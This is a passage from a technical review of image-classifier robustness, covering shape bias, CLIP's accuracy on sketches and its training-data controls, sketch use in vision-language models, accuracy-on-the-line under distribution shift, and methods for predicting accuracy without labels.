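P is the power of the strongest pattern in the image, and C is contrast sensitivity at age t, on a scale from 0 to 1. The settings β and λ control the initial threshold and how quickly it falls. With β = 0.0001 and a contrast sensitivity of zero at birth, the program would remove every pattern with power below P/10,000. As C approaches 1, the threshold approaches zero and the program keeps more of the faint patterns.

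The main experiments used ResNet-50 and ecoset, 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. Developmental training raised these to 70% and 65.0% with settings that favoured accuracy. A second group of settings raised shape bias to 83% but lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points, and a third raised shape bias to 90%, roughly the level of young children. Shape bias also increased in eight other network designs, including vision transformers.

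Lu and colleagues then tested the three parts of the programme separately. Developing contrast sensitivity alone gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for developing sharpness alone. They suggest that strong patterns mostly carry an object's overall structure, while faint ones mostly carry texture. When the team presented the same levels of blur, contrast and colour in random order, shape bias was consistently lower after the first 20 simulated months, so the variety of the images doesn't account for the whole effect.

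Training experience can move one network design most of the way from typical network behaviour to typical human behaviour on conflicting pictures. This makes it plausible that people and networks differ partly because they learn from different images, as Hermann and colleagues had proposed. But the training programme only roughly imitates childhood, because the networks still learned from labelled photographs and did not move around or handle objects as children do.

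Developmental training also improved accuracy on distorted images. Lu and colleagues tested 16 distortions. At high severities, the network with a shape bias of 83% was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one on noise, blur and weather effects, and three to four times as accurate on pixelation, compression and similar damage. They attribute this robustness to shape, but the training also included blurred images and images without faint patterns, so the cause is unclear, as it is with stylised training. The network may also have learned to rely less on high spatial frequencies, as the networks of Yin and colleagues did. That would probably reduce accuracy on images with fog or altered contrast, which the 16 distortions did not include.

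IllusionBench provides better evidence that developmental training improves the use of shape itself. The test hides 16 simple shapes, such as a cat or a teapot, in the layout of scenes such as forests and markets. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.7% of images, one trained on stylised images in 14.3%, and the most shape-biased developmental network in 36.2%. Stylised training can evidently produce a high shape bias by teaching a network to ignore texture, without teaching it to recognise large shapes.

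The developmental network also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash (21.2%) and GPT-4o (15.2%), but this comparison is less convincing. Those models were asked for one of ImageNet's 1,000 class names, and the prompt didn't mention a hidden shape, so they may have detected the shape but named the scene instead.

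## Sketches: a web-scale model trained without drawings

One network can rely much more on shape than another and still be only slightly better at recognising sketches, so reliance on texture can't fully explain why sketches are hard. A simpler explanation is that ImageNet contains almost no drawings. CLIP's training images include many, and CLIP is far more accurate on sketches than networks trained on ImageNet. Researchers took several years to work out whether CLIP could recognise objects in unfamiliar styles or did well only because it had been trained on drawings.

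### ImageNet-Sketch

In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of 50,000 black-and-white images, 50 for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, took 100 results per class and removed the irrelevant ones by hand. When a class had fewer than 50 left, they added flipped and rotated copies. The sketches are separate pictures, not altered versions of ImageNet photographs.

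AlexNet, trained on ImageNet photographs, labelled 12.0% of the sketches correctly. Some of its mistakes suggest that it relied on small details. It labelled a drawing of an Afghan hound "mop" with 74% confidence, probably because of the fur, and mistook a tricycle for a safety pin.

Wang and colleagues tried to correct this by attaching small extra classifiers to an early layer of the network, each using information from only one patch of the image. They trained the network to make these classifiers fail while still classifying the image correctly, which pushed it to combine information from across the image. Accuracy on sketches rose only to 13.1%.

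Methods that changed the texture of the training images did better. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) reports that an ordinary AlexNet reached 10.3% accuracy on sketches, compared with 17.6% for one trained on stylised photographs and 18.1% for one trained on photographs passed through random filters. These are large relative gains, but the networks still mislabelled more than four sketches in five.

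### CLIP's score and two possible reasons for it

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP and compared the best CLIP model with two of the strongest earlier networks. One was ResNeXt, a convolutional network first trained on Instagram images.

| Model | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 88.3% | 47.6% |
| ResNeXt | 86.4% | 59.1% |
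| CLIP, using only class names | 76.2% | 60.2% |
| CLIP, with a final classifier trained on ImageNet | 85.4% | 57.4% |

CLIP was 16 percentage points less accurate on sketches than on photographs, while Noisy Student was 41 points less accurate. Training a final classifier on ImageNet made CLIP better at classifying photographs and slightly worse at classifying sketches. ResNeXt, which didn't use CLIP's method, came within about a point of CLIP on sketches, which suggests that the large collection of web images mattered more than the method.

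CLIP did especially well on ImageNet-R, a test of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and the CLIP paper suggests this was because the training images included a lot of creative content. On MNIST's handwritten digits, CLIP scored only 88%, below a simple linear classifier that worked directly on the pixels. A search of the training data found almost no images like the MNIST digits. The paper concludes that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of brittle generalisation, and instead relies on a training set so varied that test images will usually resemble something in it.

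Captions alone don't explain CLIP's advantage on sketches. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested their effect using ImageNet-Captions, which pairs ImageNet photographs with text such as their original titles and tags. CLIP models trained on these pairs followed roughly the same trend on ImageNet-Sketch and other shifted tests as ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also found that both CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions and ordinary ImageNet classifiers typically lost more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on such tests. The likeliest cause of CLIP's advantage is therefore its training images.

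### Removing close matches to the test sketches

CLIP's score would mean little if its training set contained the test sketches. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION scored about 35% on test sketches with no similar image there and up to 69% on those with duplicates.

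Sketches with many similar pictures online may also be easier to classify, so this correlation doesn't show how much the matches helped. The team therefore removed the matches and trained CLIP again. They measured the similarity of two images by comparing their representations in a trained CLIP model. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then removed every LAION image that was even more similar to the sketch. For example, if a dog sketch and its closest ImageNet image had a similarity of 0.6, they removed every LAION image whose similarity to that sketch was above 0.6.

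They removed duplicates from LAION and added ImageNet's training photographs, which gave them about 200 million images. This rule then removed 8.3 million of those. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, while its accuracy on ImageNet barely changed. A network trained only on ImageNet and equally accurate on photographs would be expected to score roughly 14% on the sketches. CLIP had exceeded that score by 36 points, and the close matches accounted for only about 5 of them.

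The team concluded that CLIP had learned more general features from its large and varied training set. They also pointed out that the rule removed sketches of dogs that resembled a test sketch of a dog, but left many drawings of other animals and objects in the training set. In a later count of a similar version, from which they had removed close matches to six test sets, at least 6.4% of the images, or more than 11 million, were still renditions. The experiment showed that CLIP had not simply memorised the test, but it left open whether CLIP could recognise sketches without having seen drawings.

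### Training on photographs alone

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to remove all renditions from the training set. The researchers defined renditions mainly by texture. Photographs and realistic computer-generated images with fine texture counted as natural images, while sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. A third category, "ambiguous", held collages, pictures made up mainly of text, and photographs with large stylised elements.

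The team labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand and used 13,000 of them to train classifiers that could sort the rest. They chose two classifiers built on a CLIP model, one to find photographs and the other to find renditions. They set each classifier's confidence threshold so that 98% of the images it accepted were correct, as measured on another 3,000 of the labelled images.

The thresholds were so strict that the team discarded 64% of the roughly 200 million images, keeping 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also used the classifiers to clean the tests, because several rendition tests contained photographs and some photograph tests contained renditions.

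They then trained CLIP models of the same design from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The table shows average accuracy on five cleaned tests of photographs and seven cleaned tests of renditions, including ImageNet-Sketch:

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million photographs | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
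| 41 million photographs and 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| 57 million random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 16 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by only about a point. This is much stronger evidence than the comparison between CLIP and ImageNet classifiers, because the model design, the training method and the number of images stayed the same. The photograph-only model was the most accurate of the four on photographs, so it is unlikely that it failed on renditions because it had learned too little about the objects.

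Cleaning the tests also affected the result, because photographs left in a test of drawings overstate how well a model recognizes drawings. The photograph-only model scored 22.0% on the original rendition tests and 17.8% on the cleaned ones, while the other models' scores changed by about a point or less.

### What the ratio of 0.4 means

To see whether more photographs would solve the problem, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with smaller training sets. They divided the accuracy of each photograph-only model by that of a model trained on a random LAION sample of the same size:

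relative accuracy = accuracy after training on photographs / accuracy after training on a random sample

A ratio of 1 would mean that training only on clear photographs did no harm. At 57 million images, the averages in the table give 17.8/39.6 = 0.45 for renditions and 39.7/37.0 = 1.07 for photographs. On most individual rendition tests, the ratio stayed near 0.4 for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images.

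Extra photographs can still help a model recognise drawings when the ratio is constant. Suppose the random-sample model improves from 10% to 40% as its training set grows. At a ratio of 0.4, the photograph-only model improves from 4% to 16%. The gap between them widens from 6 to 24 percentage points, so photographs are a poor substitute for drawings even in large numbers.

The team sees no reason why the ratio should change with larger training sets. This is plausible because the ratio was stable over a 14-fold range of sizes, but many current models train on billions of images, and nobody has repeated the experiment at that scale. That would be difficult because the strict filter kept only 28% of the images as photographs.

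The filter was also imperfect. On 3,000 held-out labelled images, 95% of those it accepted as photographs were correct. If the same rate held for the whole training set, nearly 3 million of the 57 million images would not be clear photographs, though many of these would be ambiguous pictures and not drawings. The photograph-only model may therefore have been trained on some drawings. This probably raised its score on renditions, so the experiment is more likely to understate the importance of drawings than to exaggerate it.

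The random sample's advantage is harder to interpret, because 25% to 64% of its images were ambiguous, depending on the threshold, and some of these probably contained drawings or stylised elements. Between 4.5 and 7.9 million of its images were renditions by the same classifiers' estimates, and training on it worked almost as well as training on the mixture with 13 million. A few million renditions may therefore provide most of the benefit, unless the ambiguous images contributed a lot. The controlled mixtures avoid this problem because they contained only images that the filters had accepted as photographs or renditions.

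The two kinds of image also helped each other. The team added renditions to sets of photographs of different sizes, and models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on drawings. Photographs apparently teach a network many features useful for drawings, but the network needs some drawings to learn how to use them. This fits the 17.8% score, which is low but far above guessing.

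### Combining a known class with a known style

Web images are unlikely to include drawings of everything. A model might have seen photographs of both cats and dogs, but sketches only of cats. If it could separate what a picture shows from its style, it should be able to recognise a sketch of a dog. Researchers call this compositional generalisation, because the model has to combine two familiar things, dogs and sketches, in a new way.

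Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this with DomainNet, which shows the same classes in photographs and five other styles: clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles. They added different combinations of styles and classes to mostly photographic datasets, kept the total number of images similar, and trained CLIP models on the results.

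All the models were tested on the same sketches, which came from one group of classes. The models had been trained on photographs of these classes, and the possible answers were all the DomainNet classes. In the table, "other answer classes" are possible answers with no sketches in the test, and "unrelated classes" are classes that were not possible answers.

| Images added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
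|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other answer classes | 19.2% |
| Sketches of unrelated classes | 27.1% |
| The four other styles | 30.1% |
| The four other styles and sketches of other answer classes | 28.1% |
| The four other styles and sketches of unrelated classes | 36.9% |
| The four other styles and sketches including the test classes | 44.3% |

Adding four styles other than sketches to the training data raised accuracy on sketches by more than 10 points, so a model can learn something about sketches from styles such as clipart and painting. But a model that had seen sketches of some classes did no better on sketches of the other classes than one that had seen no sketches from DomainNet, and in the more varied training sets it did 2 points worse.

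Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to associate the sketch style with the classes they had seen as sketches. If every training sketch shows a cat, a horse or a cow, being a sketch is evidence against "dog". The model may label a sketch of a dog "cat", even if it recognises dogs well in photographs.

To test this, they replaced the sketches of other answer classes with ImageNet-Sketch images of classes that did not overlap with DomainNet's. The model could still learn what sketches look like, but associating the style with the new classes could not cause a wrong answer because those classes were not on the list of answers. Accuracy rose by about 8 points with little variety in style and 9 with more. This supports their explanation, although the replacement sketches also came from a different collection and may have helped for other reasons.

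Even the best of these models scored 7 points below the one trained on sketches of the test classes. On clipart, the models trained on varied styles scored about 27%, whether or not they had seen some clipart. Training on clipart of the test classes raised the score to 37%. On the very abstract doodles, CLIP failed to generalise even when its training set included many other styles.

These results suggest that CLIP does not represent style and content as two fully separate properties. Kempf and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations and found that models that generalised well shared more features between styles, as early as the intermediate layers. They attribute the failure on doodles to a lack of such shared features. A network could therefore have separate features for photographed and drawn dogs, joined only near the output. Learning to recognise more photographed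 dogs would then do little to help it recognise drawn ones.

The same idea may explain why CLIP stayed so accurate in the near-duplicate experiment. Its training set still had millions of renditions across a vast range of classes and styles, so it had much of the variety that helped in these smaller experiments, while the photograph-only training set had very little.

### Sketches in large vision-language models

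*O3SLM* (Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2025) tested how well large vision-language models use sketches. Each model received a photograph and a sketch of an object, and had to count the objects of that kind in the photograph. On photographs that usually showed several kinds of object, GPT-4o answered 16.4% of the questions correctly, Gemini 1.5 Pro 17.0%, and LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion weights, 12.1%.

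The team then trained LLaVA-1.5 further on hundreds of thousands of examples that combined sketches, photographs and text. They made many of the sketches automatically by tracing the contours of photographed objects. The resulting model, O3SLM, scored 31.3%. It scored 30.2% with hand-drawn sketches from a collection that the team had kept out of training, so it had not simply learned the style of its training sketches.

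Counting is difficult even without a sketch, so these scores are weak evidence about recognition alone. A better comparison comes from a second task, in which the model had to mark an object's position. The 13-billion-weight version of LLaVA-1.5 scored 13.4% when the object was named in words, but only 3% to 4% when a sketch replaced the name. After further training, it scored 21.0% with words and 15% to 21% with sketches. The original model could evidently find objects better than its scores with sketches suggested. Its problem may have been linking the sketch to the photograph, or handling two images at once, rather than recognising the drawn object.

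A model may also answer correctly about a sketch without using the sketch. *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs* (Utintu, Bourouis and colleagues, 2026) gave nine vision-language models a sketch, the name of what it depicted and a shuffled list of its parts, and asked them to put the parts in the order someone had drawn them. The models often matched the order people usually follow, such as drawing the body of a cup before the handle. But two of the models, retested with a blank canvas or no image, matched human drawing order at least as well. The models were using what they had learned from text about cups and drawing.

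Utintu and colleagues also measured whether five open models directed their attention to the right part of a sketch when asked where it was. Attention here means the weights that a transformer gives to different image patches. The best model's attention peaked inside the correct part in 46% of cases. In a pilot experiment, the models became substantially worse at locating parts as the images changed from photographs to greyscale images and then to increasingly abstract sketches. When the team asked about parts that the object didn't have, the models answered as if the parts were there, with replies such as "The bell of the airplane is located at the top of the wing".

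Neither study measured how accurately these models name sketches, so their results can't be compared directly with CLIP's 60.2%. The models are also much weaker than the best of 2026, and the closed models in the 2026 study were small, inexpensive versions. If a model's training data is private, even a perfect score on sketches would not show whether it needed drawings in its training data.

### A child who had seen few pictures

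*Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability* (Hochberg and Brooks, 1962) tested whether people's skill with sketches comes from a lifetime of looking at pictures, which would give them the same advantage as CLIP. The study followed a single child who, until the age of 19 months, learned words from solid objects and toys, with no instruction about pictures and very little chance to see them. The child could then name familiar objects in line drawings and photographs.

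The study tested one child on a small number of familiar objects, a much easier task than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The child had also spent 19 months watching objects move, handling them and seeing them from many angles, whereas the photograph-only CLIP model learned from still images and captions. The study therefore can't show which part of the child's experience, or which inborn ability, made the drawings recognisable. But it shows that a learner can recognise simple line drawings without first seeing the millions of renditions CLIP needed to reach about 40%.

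## Predicting accuracy on unfamiliar images from accuracy on familiar ones

Classifiers' accuracy on many shifted test sets closely follows their accuracy on new images from the training distribution. Researchers first noticed this pattern when they rebuilt some well-known test sets. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used it when they tested CLIP on sketches, comparing its score with the roughly 14% expected of an ImageNet-trained network that was equally accurate on photographs.

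### A second ImageNet test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new photographs by repeating the steps that had produced the original test images. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period, gave paid online workers similar instructions for selecting those that showed a given class, and then removed incorrect images by hand. If the old and new images had the same distribution, a classifier's accuracy on the two sets should have differed by only about a percentage point.

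On a remake of ImageNet's test set, accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points. The most accurate network dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. On a similar remake of CIFAR-10's test set, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points. Yet the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed.

Overfitting to the original test images is an unlikely cause of the drop in accuracy. If researchers had spent years choosing models that happened to suit those images, recent improvements should have been smaller on the new images. Instead, each extra percentage point of accuracy on the original test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images. Overfitting could still account for a drop of about the same size in every model.

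Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. For each photograph, they calculated the selection frequency, which is the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. They then built three versions of the test set from the same pool of photographs:

| How the team chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the frequencies of the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
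| At random from those with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contained correctly labelled photographs, but average accuracy varied by 14 points across them. The matched set is puzzling because, by this measure, its images were no harder than the originals, which had an average frequency of 0.71. However, as few as ten workers judged each photograph, so some hard images may have entered the matched set because their frequencies were high by chance.

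Selection frequency also doesn't explain why a photograph is hard to classify. Recht and colleagues suggested object size, colour filters and unusual poses as possible causes but did not test them. People did about equally well on the old and new CIFAR-10 images, so the difficulty seems to be specific to the classifiers.

### A straight line on the probit scale

The relation between old and new scores is closest to a straight line on the probit scale, which stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z. The probit of an accuracy p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the z for which Φ(z) = p. The probit of 50% is 0, that of 80% is 0.84 and that of 90% is 1.28. The line is

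Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + v

where u is the slope and v is the shift. Suppose u = 1 and v = −0.4. A classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 80% has a shifted probit of 0.84 − 0.4 = 0.44, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 67%. One with an ordinary accuracy of 90% has a shifted probit of 0.88, or about 81%. The first classifier loses 13 points and the second only 9, although both lie on the same line.

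Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, checked how widely such lines occur, using more than 3,000 trained models. These included older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests as well as neural networks. The table gives R² on the probit scale, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line accounts for:

| Training images | Shifted test images | R² |
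|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog, from CIFAR-10-C | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness, from CIFAR-10-C | 0.940 |
| Satellite photographs | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |

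On most of these tests, using more training images from the same distribution, training for longer or changing the network's size only moved a model along the line.

Classical theory only guarantees that a classifier's accuracy on ordinary and shifted images differs by no more than some measure of the distance between the two distributions. If that distance is 0.3, a classifier with 80% accuracy on ordinary images could score anywhere from 50% to 100% on shifted ones.

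### Effective robustness

Because more accurate classifiers usually do better on shifted images too, a high shifted score is weak evidence that a training method makes networks more robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore proposed measuring how far a classifier lies above the line:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − shifted accuracy predicted from ordinary accuracy

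They fitted the line to 78 standard ImageNet networks, using the logit scale, which is similar to the probit scale. For a classifier that scores 80% on ordinary images, the example line above predicts 67% on shifted ones. If the classifier actually scores 72% on the shifted images, its effective robustness is 72 − 67 = 5 points. A second classifier that scores 90% on ordinary images and 78% on shifted ones has an effective robustness of 78 − 81 = −3 points, even though it is more accurate than the first on both tests.

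Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Most methods designed to improve robustness gave little or no effective robustness on new, unaltered photographs. Networks that did unusually well on distortions such as noise and blur had only slightly higher effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test (correlation 0.24). Progress on ImageNet-C therefore poorly predicts progress on unfamiliar photographs.

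The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections, but the gains were small and inconsistent. Noisy Student was 1.1 points above the line on the rebuilt ImageNet test, while a ResNet-101 trained on the same extra images was 0.2 points below it. Training on random subsets of ImageNet lowered accuracy without changing effective robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* also notes that changing only the size of a training set does not change effective robustness. To improve it, the collection has to contain different kinds of image. CLIP's training set includes drawings, which raise the model above the line on sketches.

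A classifier can have high effective robustness and still be a bad choice. In a test that used the worst of several neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks were on average 6.7 points above the line. But those based on ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate in that test than a normally trained ResNet-50, because their accuracy on familiar images was much lower.

### How a line could arise

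Recht and colleagues give a simple model that produces a straight line. Suppose every image has a difficulty τ, every classifier has a skill s, and a classifier labels an image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). Suppose also that the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ².

If Z is a random draw from the standard bell curve, Φ(s − τ) is the probability that Z is below s − τ, or equivalently that τ + Z is below s. The sum τ + Z also follows a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ² + 1. Averaged over the test set, then,

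accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

The probit of the accuracy is therefore (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), which rises in a straight line with skill. A shifted test set has a different μ and σ, but each classifier keeps the same s. Combining the equations for the original test set (1) and the shifted one (2) to eliminate s gives the line, with

u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

If both variances are 1 and the shifted images are 0.57 harder on average, then u = 1 and v = −0.4, as in the example. If the shifted images also vary more in difficulty, the slope u falls below 1.

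The model assumes that a single number describes each classifier, so a more skilled classifier is more likely to classify any given image correctly. This was false for the networks of Yin and colleagues, where training on noise improved accuracy on noisy images but reduced it on fog. The assumption of bell curves matters less, because other simple choices also give lines. Recht and colleagues offer the model as an illustration and say it should not be taken as the true explanation.

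Even where the model fits perfectly, it doesn't explain why classifiers fail. Researchers infer difficulty from the classifiers' errors rather than measuring it from the photographs themselves, so calling the new images 0.57 harder only restates that accuracy fell. Photographs with added fog and satellite images from later years both produce lines, but the errors probably have different causes. A line can predict that a classifier will score 67%, but not which third of the images it will get wrong or what training would help.

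### A model that predicts when the line will fail

Miller and colleagues derived a line from the distribution of the images instead. In their model, two equally common classes form round clusters in d-dimensional space, centred on c and −c, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ has accuracy Φ(θ · c / (σ‖θ‖)). The distribution shift multiplies c by α and adds to it a step of length β in a random direction. It also multiplies σ by γ.

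In a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to θ, so the step hardly affects the classifier. This leaves

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in this approximation is at most (β/γσ)√(2 ln(2/δ)/d), which shrinks as d grows. If α = 0.7 and γ = 1, the approximation predicts that a classifier with 90% accuracy on familiar images will have about 82% accuracy on unfamiliar ones. This model gives a slope but, unlike the skill model, no separate shift v.

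The proof requires linear classifiers whose weights don't depend on the direction of the random step. Pretraining on other data could break this condition by giving a network information about the shift, allowing it to score above the line. The proof also requires the clusters to be equally wide in every direction. Real photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, and adding equally strong noise in all directions changes that pattern, so the model predicts that accuracies will fit a line poorly under Gaussian noise.

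Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. With ordinary Gaussian noise, the linear fit between accuracy on the original images and accuracy on the noisy ones had an R² of only 0.44. With noise that varied most in the directions in which the photographs vary most, R² rose to 0.93. This is good evidence that the pattern of variation matters, because the theory predicted which change would restore the linear relationship. But it doesn't explain why the fit is almost perfect for fog, which also alters that pattern.

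### Weak and reversed lines

On some tests, ordinary accuracy hardly predicts accuracy on unfamiliar images. Miller and colleagues trained classifiers to find tumours in images of breast cancer tissue, then tested them on images from a new hospital with different staining and imaging methods. Among classifiers with 95% ordinary accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95%.

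The relation can even reverse. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found several real datasets in which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on shifted images. They point out that in such cases, researchers who choose models by ordinary accuracy, as is common, will discard the models that do best on shifted images, and so may never notice the reversal.

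*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the correct label, can be enough to reverse the relation between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on shifted ones. For a linear classifier, the paper proves a lower bound on the error on shifted data and gives the conditions under which that bound is large. When the relation is reversed, a single number can't summarize a model's skill, because whatever raises accuracy on familiar images lowers it on shifted ones.

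A weak correlation may also reflect the choice of models. Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compared 3,000 vision transformers on eight shifted tests, including ImageNet-Sketch. Within each group of networks, ordinary accuracy varied by about 1.4 points on average, while shifted accuracy varied by about 3.8, and by up to 11.9 on one test. Ho and colleagues conclude that ordinary accuracy is not a very good guide to shifted accuracy. But a linear trend that holds from 20% to 80% accuracy may be hard to see among models that differ by a point or two. The 3,000 networks also weren't independent, because they took their weights from three large trained networks.

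### Networks that differ only in their random seed

A random seed determines a network's starting weights and other random parts of training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned a larger network, pretrained on 300 million images, 30 times with different seeds. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets. The distorted images use the highest severity of distortion, and ObjectNet is a set of photographs of objects in varied settings and positions.

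| Test images | ResNet-50 | Larger pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The 50 ResNet-50 networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. If their scores on pixelated images follow a bell curve, the best and worst networks would differ by about 11 points. Sampling error is only about 0.2 points with 50,000 test images, so it can't explain the difference. Ordinary accuracy can't explain it either, because on a line with slope 1, a difference of 0.1 points on ImageNet corresponds to a difference of about 0.1 points on pixelated images.

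D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. The same training data and procedure can produce many classifiers that do equally well on ordinary images, and chance determines which one a developer gets. If those classifiers classify pixelated images differently, the developer can't tell which one they have from ordinary test images alone and would have to test on pixelated images too.

The experiment is compatible with the lines that Miller and colleagues found. AlexNet and the best ImageNet networks differ by more than 25 points in ordinary accuracy, and differences that large can predict shifted accuracy well even if networks with equal ordinary accuracy vary by a few points on shifted images. Pixelation was also an extreme case, as the standard deviation across ResNet-50 seeds was only 0.2 to 0.3 points for changed brightness and ObjectNet.

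All 50 networks trained on the same images, so a shortage of pixelated training images can't explain why some did better than others, though it could explain why the average was only 19.7%.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

A developer without labels for unfamiliar images can't measure a classifier's accuracy on them. One way to estimate it is from the classifier's confidence. Suppose the classifier labels 80% of ordinary images correctly, and 80% of all the ordinary images receive a confidence above 0.7. If only 65% of the unfamiliar images receive a confidence above 0.7, the predicted accuracy on them is 65%.

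Another method compares the answers of several classifiers. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when accuracy follows a line, so does the share of images on which two classifiers give the same answer. Measuring this agreement requires no labels, so a developer can use it to estimate the line and then predict accuracy.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten prediction methods on 29 shifted test sets, using 1,444 trained models. For each test set, they calculated the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy, which is 1 if a method ranks the models perfectly. The table gives the results for three of the better methods. The method in the last column compares the predicted labels of the new images with the true labels of ordinary ones.

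| Shifted test images | Confidence | Agreement | Predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortions in CIFAR-10-C | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds: water birds shown on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 |
| CelebA: blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 |
| CheXpert: X-rays of one group of ill patients | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

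Predictions were good for distortions and even for sketches, but poor for the last three tests, which consist of small subpopulations. In CelebA, the task is to decide whether a person is blond, and most blond people in the training images are women. Networks therefore tend to use gender as a shortcut and label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. A method that relies on confidence then wrongly predicts high accuracy on images of blond men.

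Yu and colleagues tested whether small subpopulations are hard to predict in general by treating each of the seven categories in another dataset as a subpopulation. These categories did not have the same strong but misleading link between a cue and the label. The average correlation for five methods was between 0.64 and 0.79 in every category, which supports the view that misleading cues caused the failures. But the CelebA result is imprecise because its test group has only 180 images and the comparison covers 30 models.

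### Clues in a network's internal representation

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, tried to predict failure without using any unfamiliar images. A network represents each training class as a cloud of points, one for each image. Chou and colleagues measured the shape of these clouds in the layer before the final classifier and related it to how easily a straight boundary could separate them:

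N = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²))

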